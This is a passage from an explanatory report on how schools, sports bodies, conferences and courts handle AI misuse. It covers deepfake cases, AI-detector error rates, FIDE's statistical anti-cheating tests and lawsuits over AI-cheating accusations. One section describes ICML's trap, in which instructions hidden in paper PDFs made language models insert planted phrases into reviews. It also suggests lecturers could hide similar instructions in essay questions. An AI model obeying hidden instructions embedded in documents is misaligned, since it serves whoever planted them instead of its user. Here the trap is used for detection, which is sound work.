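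Police announced Darien's arrest on 25 April 2024, 99 days after the clip appeared, and the school system said the same day that it was recommending his dismissal. A year later he entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, in which he did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors could prove the charge. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. The county's chief prosecutor had said in 2024 that the maximum for this offence was only six months.

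Eiswert never returned to Pikesville and now runs a middle school in the same county. In January 2025 he sued Darien and the school system, alleging that the system had refused to correct the record and had been careless in checking Darien before hiring him. The Baltimore Banner had found at least 29 false claims on four of Darien's job applications. The parties settled late in 2025, so no court decided whether the school system had treated Eiswert wrongly. The system would not disclose the terms.

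Putting him on leave was probably defensible, since he was receiving threats and the school could barely function. The superintendent could have explained that the leave was for his safety and that he said the clip was fake. She could also have ordered her own analysis of the recording that week. Either step would have been a small burden compared with the harm of leaving him under suspicion until the police finished.

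### The fake images of Jaime Chapman

Players and agents have a duty to cooperate with the NRL's Integrity Unit when it investigates them, but strangers on the internet do not. In May 2025, days before a major interstate match, Jaime Chapman, who plays for the Gold Coast Titans in the league's women's competition, told her Instagram followers that images of her circulating online were fake. She said it had "happened a few times and needs to stop", according to Zero Tackle.

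Chapman reported the images to her club and the Integrity Unit. In *Titans supporting Chapman after fake malicious images* (2025), the Gold Coast Titans said they were working with the unit and New South Wales Police to trace where the images came from. None of the three appears to have announced who made them. That does not prove the search failed, because police may warn someone or close a case without publishing anything. But Chapman's teammates, and anyone thinking of doing the same to them, have seen nobody face consequences.

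Tracing an anonymous image usually means working backwards from the first post. An investigator needs the account's email address and login records from the platform. The login records may contain an internet address, and the internet provider can look up which customer was using it at that time. The investigator then has to find out who in that household made the image, probably by searching their devices. A club can look for the first post itself. It can ask the platform for the account records but can't compel it to provide them, and the later steps need police powers. If the person used software that hides their internet address, even police may be unable to trace them beyond the platform's records.

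The law may also have made Chapman's case less of a priority. According to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice, the state offence of creating a sexual deepfake covers only acts from 16 February 2026. If the images of Chapman were sexual, whoever shared them could have faced the federal charge, but someone who only made them would probably have committed no deepfake offence.

The league can't do much for other women who work around the game either. Tiffany Salmond, a New Zealand broadcaster who reported from the sidelines of NRL matches, had already spoken publicly about online trolls making explicit deepfakes of her. In October 2025, NZ Herald's *'You don’t make deepfakes of women you overlook'* reported that she said the abuse had become worse. If a player had made the images, the league could have suspended him.

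### Hidden instructions at a machine-learning conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research, found a way to get strong proof of AI misuse without searching anyone's devices. Researchers who submit papers to ICML often have to review other people's submissions. In 2026, the conference assigned reviewers to one of two policies. Policy A banned the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers stated a preference, and the conference did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers who broke their assigned rule could have their own papers rejected.

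The trap, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, worked as follows:

1. The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two of them at random for each submitted paper.
2. They put an instruction in the paper's PDF file that a language model would read but a person looking at the page would not see. It told the model to include those two phrases in the review.
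3. They searched the reviews written under Policy A for the phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the trap and was simply mentioning it.

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains more than 14 billion possible pairs. If an honest review contains ten of the phrases, the chance that the organisers drew two of those ten for that paper is (10 ÷ 170,000) × (9 ÷ 169,999), or about 1 in 320 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000. The calculation is convincing because it depends on the organisers' own random draw and hardly at all on how an honest reviewer writes. An AI detector, by contrast, might flag a reviewer whose writing is unusually regular.

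The trap flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all those submitted, by 506 reviewers. Of those reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected those papers, 497 in all, or about 2% of all submissions. It deleted the flagged reviews and entirely removed 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Some reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

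This evidence is far stronger than what universities usually have, but it shows only that the review contained text from a language model that had been given the paper. The organisers did not judge the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. A reviewer might have passed the work to an assistant who used the model, though the reviewer would still be responsible for what they submitted.

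The trap also misses many offenders. Most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests, but a reviewer could delete the phrases or rewrite the text, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, so the true number of violations was presumably higher, perhaps much higher.

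A lecturer could hide a similar instruction in an essay question. Unlike a police sting, it would not tempt anyone to break the rules, and a student who did not use a chatbot would rarely notice it. But a blind student's screen reader might read the instruction aloud, and the student might follow it in good faith. Students would also warn one another within hours, and anyone who typed the question into a chatbot by hand would not copy the hidden instruction. ICML still caught hundreds of people after the method became known, probably because reviewers are busy and many did not expect anyone to check.

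ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* states that the conference collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask. The diamond exchanges Lisa Bernstein studied shared names in much the same way.

### Which cases institutions can solve alone

An institution can usually solve a case alone if the misuse happened in a place or on a system it controls, and if its rules forbid something it can observe there. FIDE could search the toilets, ICML could put text into the papers it sent out, and KPMG Australia could monitor its own tests. None of them needed the police. The argument for institutions acting first is strongest for this kind of misuse, which includes cheating in supervised exams and uploading confidential files from a company computer.

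Identifying an unknown person who made a deepfake takes the state's powers, because the evidence is on private phones and in the records of companies that have no obligation to the institution. This supports leaving the worst cases to public authorities, though a police investigation may be slow or fail. At Pikesville, the phone that held the best evidence stayed locked for nine months. In Chapman's case, the police may never have identified anyone.

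The evidence from these cases most favours divided enforcement. Neither the school system nor the police could have built the whole Pikesville case alone, because the school's records showed the AI searches and the quarrel, while the police could get into the phone. But an institution that calls the police still has work to do. Above all, the school system needed to take an early, fair look at Eiswert's side of the story. Supporters of court-like safeguards can reasonably claim that point, since they would have had the school system weigh his denial, and his suspicion of Darien, before it said anything in public that made him sound guilty.

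When a student denies using AI to write a take-home essay, checking the student's laptop and chatbot account would often settle the matter, but a university has no right to search them and police will not seek a warrant over coursework. Many universities have therefore turned to software that examines the essay itself.

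## Can AI detectors and statistics prove misuse?

### How a detector produces a score

An AI detector's score reflects how closely the wording of an essay resembles the text that language models typically produce.

The simplest detectors measure predictability. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a chatbot mostly picks likely words. The detector runs its own language model over the essay and records the probability of each word the writer used. Suppose the probabilities for a four-word phrase are 50%, 50%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Their product is 1 in 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the phrase's perplexity. On average, the words were as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words. A phrase with probabilities of 10%, 5%, 5% and 2.5% has a perplexity of 20. Low perplexity across a whole essay suggests AI, but a person who writes short sentences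 in common words will also score low.

Most commercial detectors now rely on a classifier. The company collects many texts it knows people wrote and others it knows AI wrote, then trains a model to tell them apart. The model can catch text that a perplexity test would miss, but explaining to an accused student why it flagged a particular sentence is hard.

Turnitin, an American company whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added a classifier of this type in 2023. The software cuts an essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and averages the results. The lecturer sees a percentage. A score of 84% means the software estimates that AI wrote 84% of the essay, not that there is an 84% chance the student cheated.

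A detector flags any text that scores above a cut-off. With a higher cut-off, it flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text, so a claim of "99% accuracy" means little without both error rates. Even a correct flag may not show misconduct, because some assignments allow students to use AI for translation or grammar.

### From a flag to a probability of guilt

The false-positive rate is the share of honest essays that a detector flags. But a disciplinary panel needs to know what share of flagged essays are honest. That depends on how common AI writing is among the essays tested, which is called the base rate.

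If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 85% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 85 AI essays and 9 honest ones. So 9 of its 94 flags would be wrong. The table varies these inputs, which are illustrative and do not describe any particular product.

| AI essays per 1,000 | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
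|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 85 | 9 | 9 of 94 (10%) |
| 100 | 4% | 85 | 36 | 36 of 121 (30%) |
| 20 | 1% | 17 | about 10 | 10 of 27 (37%) |

In every row, a flag is still more likely to be right than wrong. A panel that applied the balance of probabilities mechanically could convict all 121 students in the second row, 36 of them innocent, and claim to have met its standard of proof. A flag is more likely to be wrong than right only if AI wrote fewer than about 1 in 86 of the essays at a 1% false-positive rate, or fewer than about 1 in 22 at a 4% rate.

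Nobody knows the true base rate. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 18% of undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work, but we can't work out from that how many essays contained it. The rate also depends on which essays get tested. If a lecturer checks only the essays she already suspects, a smaller share of her flags will be wrong than if a university scans everything.

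Cheats can also make flags less reliable by learning to disguise AI text. If this lowers the detector's catch rate from 85% to 40%, the first row has 40 correct flags and the same 9 wrong ones, against honest students. The share of wrong flags nearly doubles, to 18%.

Other evidence can greatly change the odds of guilt. In the first row, the odds that a flagged student cheated are 85 to 9. Suppose the student produces a file history showing nine evenings of drafting, and honest students are 20 times as likely as cheats to have one. The odds fall to 4.25 to 9, or about a 32% chance of guilt, and the panel should clear the student. If the essay instead cites an invented source, and cheats are five times as likely as honest students to do that, the odds rise to 425 to 9, or a 98% chance of guilt.

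### Measured error rates

Several of the studies that critics cite most often are now old for this field. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes a 2024 test on 805 samples in which detectors were on average 39.5% accurate on unmodified AI text and 17.4% accurate after someone disguised it in simple ways. Some tools classed half of the human writing as AI. A university that buys the best current product should expect better accuracy.

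*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 working paper by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even when the text had been through a "humanizer", a program students might use to make AI text look human. It was the only detector that could hold false positives to 0.5% and still catch AI text reliably. At that rate, about 5 of the 90 flags in the first row of the table would be wrong. The tests used material such as reviews, news articles and novels, so the result may not carry over to coursework.

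People can also identify AI writing well. In a 2025 experiment by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, five people who often used chatbots for writing judged whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by a person or by AI, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. A single expert is less reliable, and may wrongly suspect 4% or more of human texts. If five readers each made that mistake independently 4% of the time, a majority would wrongly suspect only about one in 1,700 human texts. Their errors won't be fully independent, because the same odd style will mislead several readers. Still, a department could have several colleagues read a disputed essay without telling them which student wrote it. Few departments seem to do this.

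The evidence on people writing in a second language is more troubling, though also dated. In a 2023 study, Stanford researchers ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Aformeziem reports that the tools misclassified more than 61% of these essays as AI-written but were nearly always right about essays by native speakers. People writing in a second language tend to use shorter sentences and a narrower vocabulary, which lowers perplexity.

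The study tested only 91 of these essays, compared them with the work of American schoolchildren and did not include Turnitin, which later reported that its own detector showed no significant bias against such writers. So the 61% figure should not be used as an error rate for today's software. But the weakness it exposed comes from how predictability tests work, so a university with many overseas students needs its supplier's error rate for those students as well as the overall average.

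Aformeziem also mentions an autistic student whose university accused and penalised them based on a detector's result, then cleared them. The same software had flagged an earlier piece by the student, which also turned out to be entirely human-written.

### Washington State and Australian Catholic University

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the plagiarism checker. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the vice provost to instructors, gives one reason for the decision. In 33% of the AI cases that went to the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025, the board found the student "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector result with no other evidence.

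This does not mean that a third of the accused students were innocent. The university does not accept a detector score as the only evidence, so the boards had to clear guilty and innocent students alike. The figure is also reported without the number of cases. But it does show that many instructors treated the score as proof, and that the university held hearings on cases it could not win. That should worry people who want institutions to act first as much as people who want more safeguards.

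Davis also estimated how many false accusations the software might produce. Washington State ran 148,547 assessments through it in autumn 2024, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags if people wrote every assessment. If AI wrote a tenth of them, the figure would be about 1,340, which is still a lot for one university in one term, though instructors would not have pursued every flag.

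His other objections concerned fairness more than accuracy. Only the instructor could see Turnitin's report, so a student could not raise a problem before being accused. Instructors who pasted work into outside detectors might also breach students' privacy or intellectual property rights. Several large universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, had already banned the tool in misconduct cases. According to Aformeziem, the University of Waterloo in Canada dropped it in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026.

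Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025 after concluding that it was ineffective. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called those figures "substantially overstated". She said that investigators had dismissed about a quarter of referrals for all kinds of misconduct, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

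The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, the university could have confirmed at most about 600 breaches that didn't involve AI. If these were half of all confirmed breaches, it confirmed at most about 1,200. But dismissing a quarter of the referrals would leave 4,500. Either the documents greatly overstate the number of AI cases, as Broadley suggests, or thousands of referrals ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. The share of students whom the university wrongly accused of using AI could therefore be much higher than a quarter, or lower.

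Broadley also said the university "immediately" dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's report, but Bergin saw emails suggesting that staff regularly relied on the report alone. A paramedic student whose essay the software rated 84% AI asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Officials asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice Broadley said had ended.

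Clearing people took months. One nursing student waited six months, with her transcript marked "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this contributed to her missing out on one. The university acknowledged delays and said it regretted their effect. A student in that position suffers much of the harm of a penalty before any finding, and being cleared later doesn't undo it.

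Universities have an understandable reason to keep their detectors, since oral exams and supervised writing take more staff time per student. Aformeziem concedes that this is why short-staffed institutions turned to software. A detector can still help a marker decide which essays to discuss with their authors. Both universities were wrong to let staff use it in place of that discussion.

### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

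Chess officials can use a player's rating to predict how well they should play, and they can evaluate every move with the same computer engine. Essay markers have nothing comparable, except perhaps a student's earlier work.

*Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes the method FIDE relies on. Kenneth Regan, an American computer scientist, starts with a quick screening test that counts how often a player's moves match the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish. A player rated near 2100, a strong amateur, should match about 50 times in 100 moves. The expected match rate ranges only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, the level of the world's best.

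The screening test converts each result to a scale on which 50 is normal and every 5 points is one standard deviation, the usual distance from the average. An honest player will reach 65 by chance about once in 750 tests, and exceed 70 about once in 30,000. An arbiter can get these scores within an hour of the games finishing, and may reasonably dismiss a complaint with no other evidence if the score is below 60.

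The screening test is not meant for judging guilt, because some games contain many positions with one obvious move, where anybody would match the engine. A full test, which takes hours per game, estimates how likely someone with the player's rating was to find each move in each position. Regan says it most often shows that the player faced easier choices than usual, and the suspicious result then returns to normal.

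The full test produces a z-score, the number of standard deviations between what the player did and what the model expected:

z = (actual result − expected result) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 62 of 100 moves. If we treat each move as a coin flip, the expected number of matches is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so z is (62 − 50) ÷ 5 = 2.4. Over 400 moves at the same rate, the player would match 248 against an expected 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so z is 4.8. A match rate that could be luck over a couple of games is very hard to explain by luck over a whole tournament. Regan's actual calculation combines three measures, including how much worse the player's moves were than the best ones.

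FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the z-scores that count as evidence.

| Situation | Threshold | How often an honest player would exceed it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Online, no other evidence | 4.25 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| In person, no other evidence | 5.00 | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| Other evidence exists | 2.50 | About 1 in 160 |

The in-person threshold is higher because cheating in person is rarer. Regan puts the rate at roughly 1 player in 10,000, against about 1 in 50 online. Of 100,000 online performances, about 2,000 would be by cheats, and if half of those scored above 4.25, there would be about 1,000 guilty players for each innocent one, which matches the odds FIDE gives. In person, 3.5 million performances would include 350 by cheats, and if half of those scored above 5.00, the odds would be 175 to 1, a 99.4% probability of guilt. FIDE takes "comfortable satisfaction",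 the standard of proof in sport, to mean between 99% and 99.9% in chess.

FIDE accepts a statistical result that would occur by chance one time in 160 only as support for other evidence. Even that threshold is stricter than the 1% false-positive rate that universities have accepted for AI detectors.

Above the thresholds, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to prove otherwise. Supporters of court-like safeguards can fairly object that honest players have no obvious way to prove their innocence, like the Australian students who were asked for their search histories. The risk of error is far smaller in chess, but only if the model is right.

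An outdated rating can make the z-score misleading. By Regan's figures, 300 rating points are worth nearly 5 extra matches per 100 moves. If a child has improved by 300 points since their rating was last accurate, their z-score over 400 moves would be almost 2 higher without any cheating, unless the analyst allowed for the improvement.

Officials can also mislead themselves by picking out the oddest result from a large pool of players. FIDE's prize events generate almost 100,000 player results a year, so chance should produce about three screening scores above 70. In 2023 Regan found a score of 75 from a player rated in the 1400s who took only four points from nine games, an unlikely result for someone with a computer's help. At the full test's threshold of 5.00, chance would produce one false positive about every 35 years, even if officials tested every performance.

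The test is much weaker against occasional help than against sustained cheating. A grandmaster rated 2600 would match the engine on about 58% of moves without help. If he looked up two moves in a 40-move game, he would gain less than one extra match on average, which would raise the z-score by only about 0.3. That may be why the analysis of Kirill Shevchenko's games found nothing unusual although he admitted using a phone. The test will probably miss a strong player who consults an engine once at the critical moment.

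### The phone in Ljubljana

The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Alleged Cheating at 'Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025'* (2026) concerned a player under 18. After the fifth round, arbiters found a phone hidden in his shoe with the position from his game open on Chess.com. FIDE's investigators asked Regan to analyse the games but did not use his report in their conclusions, and in April 2026 the commission decided that further analysis of the report was not relevant.

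That was sensible, because the phone and the open position were enough to prove an attempt, whatever his z-score. A low score might have shown only that he used the phone briefly or badly. The commission banned him from chess worldwide for two years. It took into account his age, inexperience and clean record, but counted his and his mother's failure to reply against him. It also cited three earlier cases of players using phones in toilets, including Shevchenko's.

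### Vladimir Kramnik's accusations

FIDE's most important ruling on statistics in 2026 punished the accuser, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik of Russia. Since September 2023, he had posted statistics about other grandmasters on social media, naming a player, giving a figure and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. He concentrated on Titled Tuesday, a weekly online tournament on Chess.com that he nicknamed "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he published a list of twelve leading players under that nickname, adding the word "Enjoy".

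Kramnik's targets included David Navara, a Czech grandmaster who told FIDE that the accusations had brought on panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster who died in October 2025 aged 29. FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating, did not claim that Kramnik had caused Naroditsky's death, and Kramnik denied any responsibility for either man's distress.

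Much of the argument was about winning streaks, which look more suspicious than they are. A player who wins 95% of his online games because most opponents are far weaker has a 13% chance of winning his next 40 in a row. Over 2,000 games he will fail to win about 100, and a new streak can begin after each, so he should have about 13 streaks of 40 wins or more. Someone who posts only one of those streaks can make him look like a cheat.

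The Fair Play Commission asked experts to check. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him, because he studied "overperforming" streaks, not winning streaks. He also said that his posts were requests for investigation that FIDE had ignored. He refused to answer the investigators' questions.

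In *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, dated 3 July 2026, a three-member chamber of the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission found Kramnik guilty on eight of eleven charges. The chamber was unanimous on two of them, bullying and failing to act as a role model. A majority also found him guilty of disrespecting others' dignity, harassment, psychological abuse, unjustified accusations, reckless accusations of cheating and failing to cooperate. A majority acquitted him of breaching integrity, breaching accountability and harming reputations.

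The chamber did not decide whether Kramnik's statistics worked. It held that the experts could not definitively prove his method unreliable because he had never fully disclosed it. But under FIDE's rules, an accusation that is reckless or lacks proper grounds is an offence even if nobody shows it to be false. The majority held that a home-made method without scientific validation could not justify naming people in public, and neither could a good reason for private inquiry. Kramnik could have used FIDE's confidential reporting procedure. The chamber added that operators of established anti-cheating systems do not publish results about named individuals. A lecturer who posted detector scores beside students' names would be making much the same mistake.

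The chamber's chair, Khaled Arfa, disagreed with most of this. He thought that publishing statistics was not in itself an accusation, and that Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion because other leading players had complained about cheating in Titled Tuesday. He also thought it wrong to hold the unverified method against Kramnik when the experts had seen only fragments of it. This last point is the weakest, because Kramnik could have shown them the rest, and a person who accuses others should have to show their full method.

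The chamber also set aside evidence from FIDE's management that it considered unreliable. Management had supported its complaint mainly with hyperlinks to posts, although the rules require copies because a live page can change or vanish before an appeal. A university should likewise save the detector report it relied on, since a software update may give the same essay a different score a year later.

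The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine, but the chamber read the rules as forbidding both a ban and a fine for the same breach. It banned him worldwide for two years from FIDE competitions and from working as an arbiter, organiser, coach, trainer or federation representative. It suspended the last 12 months of the ban for a probationary period of three years, on condition that he commits no further breach. He must also do 12 months of unpaid service for the chess community.

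Press reports differed on the length of Kramnik's ban. Williams (2026), in *Chess federation suspends Kramnik for public cheating allegations against Daniel Naroditsky*, put it at a minimum of one year, while the summary of Kommersant's *Год без права хода* (2026) gives two years. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *ФИДЕ отстранила Владимира Крамника от соревнований на один год* (2026) describes one year followed by three years of probation. These versions are compatible, because FIDE confirms that the active ban lasts one year if he commits no further violations.

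According to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026), the Court of Arbitration for Sport has scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026 on Kramnik's appeal against FIDE's decision, and he is separately suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000. No ruling appears to be public yet.

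## What courts and ombudsmen have required of disciplinary panels

Kramnik could take his ban to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which can examine the facts from scratch. A student whom a university panel has found guilty of using AI has to go to a court or, in England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Both mostly check how the panel reached its decision and seldom decide for themselves whether AI wrote the work.

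### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, enrolled in August 2024 at Adelphi, a private university in Garden City, New York. According to the judge in his case (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*), he submitted a history essay that November after working on it with a tutor from Adelphi's support programme for autistic students. Turnitin rated the essay 100% AI-generated, and his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero.

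Oelze asked Newby whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that can also generate text. Newby says he denied using it to write the essay. Oelze reported that Newby denied that AI wrote the essay but admitted using Grammarly. Oelze recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity and sent the case to Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe.

Newby sent LaCombe a written denial with results from two other detectors, run by his parents, that gave a 0% chance that AI wrote the essay. On 3 December LaCombe told him that "Oelze has found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze emailed Newby the next day, surprised because he had expected LaCombe's team to decide, so each man had apparently left the decision to the other. Newby appealed, and LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence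 good enough.

Newby then went to court. Applying New York's tests for private universities, Justice Marber gave four reasons for annulling the decision:

1. Oelze's email undermined his own accusation, on which everything else rested.
2. Adelphi's Student Bill of Rights promised an adviser of the student's choice, and Newby did not get one.
3. LaCombe did not consider the two contrary detector results, although the rules promised a meaningful chance to be heard.
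4. LaCombe ruled on the appeal against his own decision, which made the promised appeal worthless.

She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and cancel the workshop, but did not award the tuition refund and costs he had asked for.

Marber's first reason is the most doubtful. Oelze advised Newby on how to contest the finding, but he did not say he had changed his mind about the essay. The other reasons are stronger because they rest on promises Adelphi had published. Adelphi argued that only its separate Code of Academic Integrity applied. Marber replied that the general conduct code, which contains the Bill of Rights, made no exception for plagiarism.

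The judge did not decide whether Turnitin was right. Newsday reported that Adelphi defended the software in court as reliable and accurate, and cited Oelze's ten years of grading. The two detectors that favoured Newby may be no better than Turnitin, so their results are weak evidence that he wrote the essay. But an official who accepts one score as proof of guilt should be able to explain why two opposite scores do not matter.

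The Adelphi ruling came from New York's Supreme Court, which is a state trial court, so judges elsewhere need not follow it. Some reports wrongly call the case federal, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a list kept by a company that helps students with their essays. Adelphi does not appear to have appealed.

### Yang v. University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, had a far fuller hearing than Newby and lost. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour exam that allowed class materials but banned AI. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the graders thought his answers didn't read like his earlier writing and found ideas in them that the classes had not covered. When the graders gave ChatGPT the exam questions, its answers had examples and phrasing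 very similar to his, including some exact matches.

Yang sent the university a 35-page denial. Its conduct office offered to settle the case informally if he accepted expulsion, but he chose a formal hearing before five faculty members and students. An advocate represented him, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. When the advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, the chair stopped him, because the committee "does not create new evidence".

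That decision is open to question. The graders' comparison was central to the case, and fresh answers might have shown whether ChatGPT's wording varied between attempts. The panel could have let Yang run the test beforehand and submit the results, giving the university time to respond.

A U of M disciplinary panel unanimously found a student guilty of cheating with AI. According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, not on AI-detection evidence. It also counted irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony against him. The university expelled him, and he lost his legal right to stay in the United States.

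Yang sued university officials in federal court for more than $4 million and his place back. The judge dismissed the suit in October 2025. Yang had argued that the decision was so arbitrary that it violated the Constitution, but he would have had to show bad faith or a substantial departure from academic norms. He also claimed that the procedure was unfair, but the judge held that notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal satisfied due process. The judge also found this claim premature because Yang had not yet used all his remedies under state law.

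Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the first claim with prejudice, so the student cannot bring it again. LCW describes the dismissal as without prejudice, presumably referring to the claim about procedure.

In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals also upheld the expulsion. It asked whether substantial evidence supported the finding, meaning evidence a reasonable person could accept as enough. Yang complained that the panel had interrupted him, limited his cross-examination and admitted unreliable material, including an AI-probability score. He also said the university had not given him a link to some of the AI-generated evidence until the end of the hearing. The court replied that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months. Some of his other lawsuits, which included one against a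 professor and one under Minnesota's data law, were still open that month.

The courts' rulings on procedure were well supported. The factual finding is harder to assess because it depended heavily on graders who already suspected Yang. Skilled readers can identify AI text well when they don't know who wrote it, but neither court seems to have asked how often these graders were right.

### Rignol v. Yale

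Yale gave Thierry Rignol, a French businessman on its executive MBA programme, a one-year suspension before deciding whether he had used AI. He had taken a four-hour exam in spring 2024 that allowed books but not the internet. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* (2025) reports that he submitted 30 pages, while most of the class wrote closer to 20.

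A teaching assistant flagged Rignol's exam, the only one of 72 to be flagged. A professor ran it through the detector GPTZero, which rated several answers as likely AI-generated, and found that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's. Rignol also did relatively badly on the question where AI was least helpful. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) adds that the teachers doubted anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, but that they did not test whether it was possible.

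In August Yale repeatedly asked a student for the Word file behind his exam PDF. He did not explain until the hearing in November that he had written the exam in Apple Pages, and he then sent that file within an hour. The committee asked him to come back the same day with his laptop, but he asked to come the following week. That evening the committee found that he had not been "forthcoming" and suspended him. He appealed, and the deputy dean told the committee to rule on the AI charge as well. The committee found him guilty and gave him an F.

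Rignol sued in February 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025) lists the claims in the original complaint, which include breach of contract and discrimination against him as a non-native speaker of English. He has since also alleged that Yale wanted to punish him for his conservative views.

Judge Sarah Russell has not yet ruled on whether Yale treated Rignol lawfully. In May 2025 she refused to let him return early, because money could compensate him for lost earnings if he won. Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025) reported in November that she had paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case. By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts and was not close to trial. The suspension was due to end in autumn 2025, so a win would come too late to prevent it.

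Suing also exposed Rignol to a search that Yale could not have forced on him before. Keller (2025) reported in *Yale Can Examine Student's Electronics In AI Cheating Probe* that a judge let the university examine Rignol's laptop and other devices for its defence. A student with nothing to hide may welcome this, since the laptop could contain the best evidence of innocence.

The suspension, unlike the F, was for poor cooperation. Yale, like FIDE, punishes people who do not cooperate, and a panel without that power could do little about someone who ignored its emails. One judge asked at a hearing why a cooperative professional would not simply have replied that he used Pages, though Yale could have asked for "the original file in whatever program you used". Rignol's lawyers also argue that a year's suspension for poor cooperation pushes accused students towards false confessions.

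### A lawsuit against the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan put a student on probation for using AI in course papers and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that she has been diagnosed with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that she says her disabilities affect her writing in ways people mistake for AI. She sued in February 2026 under disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process.

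According to GradPilot, her complaint says that an instructor gave an AI tool her outline and treated the similarity between the result and her paper as proof that she had used AI. If so, the test was badly designed, because two texts based on the same outline will make the same points in the same order, whoever wrote them. The instructor would have needed to know how closely the tool's version resembled papers that students were known to have written themselves.

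GradPilot reports that the judge refused an injunction in May 2026 and still has to rule on the university's motion to dismiss. In July the judge refused to let the student sue as "Jane Doe", finding that fear for her reputation and future career as a doctor was not enough. Rignol's judge had also refused him anonymity. Universities keep misconduct cases confidential, so a student who goes to court to clear their name may have to make the accusation public.

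GradPilot lists two lawsuits involving schools. In Massachusetts, the parents of a Hingham high school pupil challenged his punishment for using AI in a history project. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to raise his grade or remove the detention from his record, because the school had "reasonably concluded" that he broke its rules. In California, a father sued the Palo Alto school district in May 2026 after Turnitin rated his son's essay 76% AI. He alleges that Turnitin flagged far more boys than girls in the class. The case is pending.

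### Exams in Delhi and a thesis in Dubai

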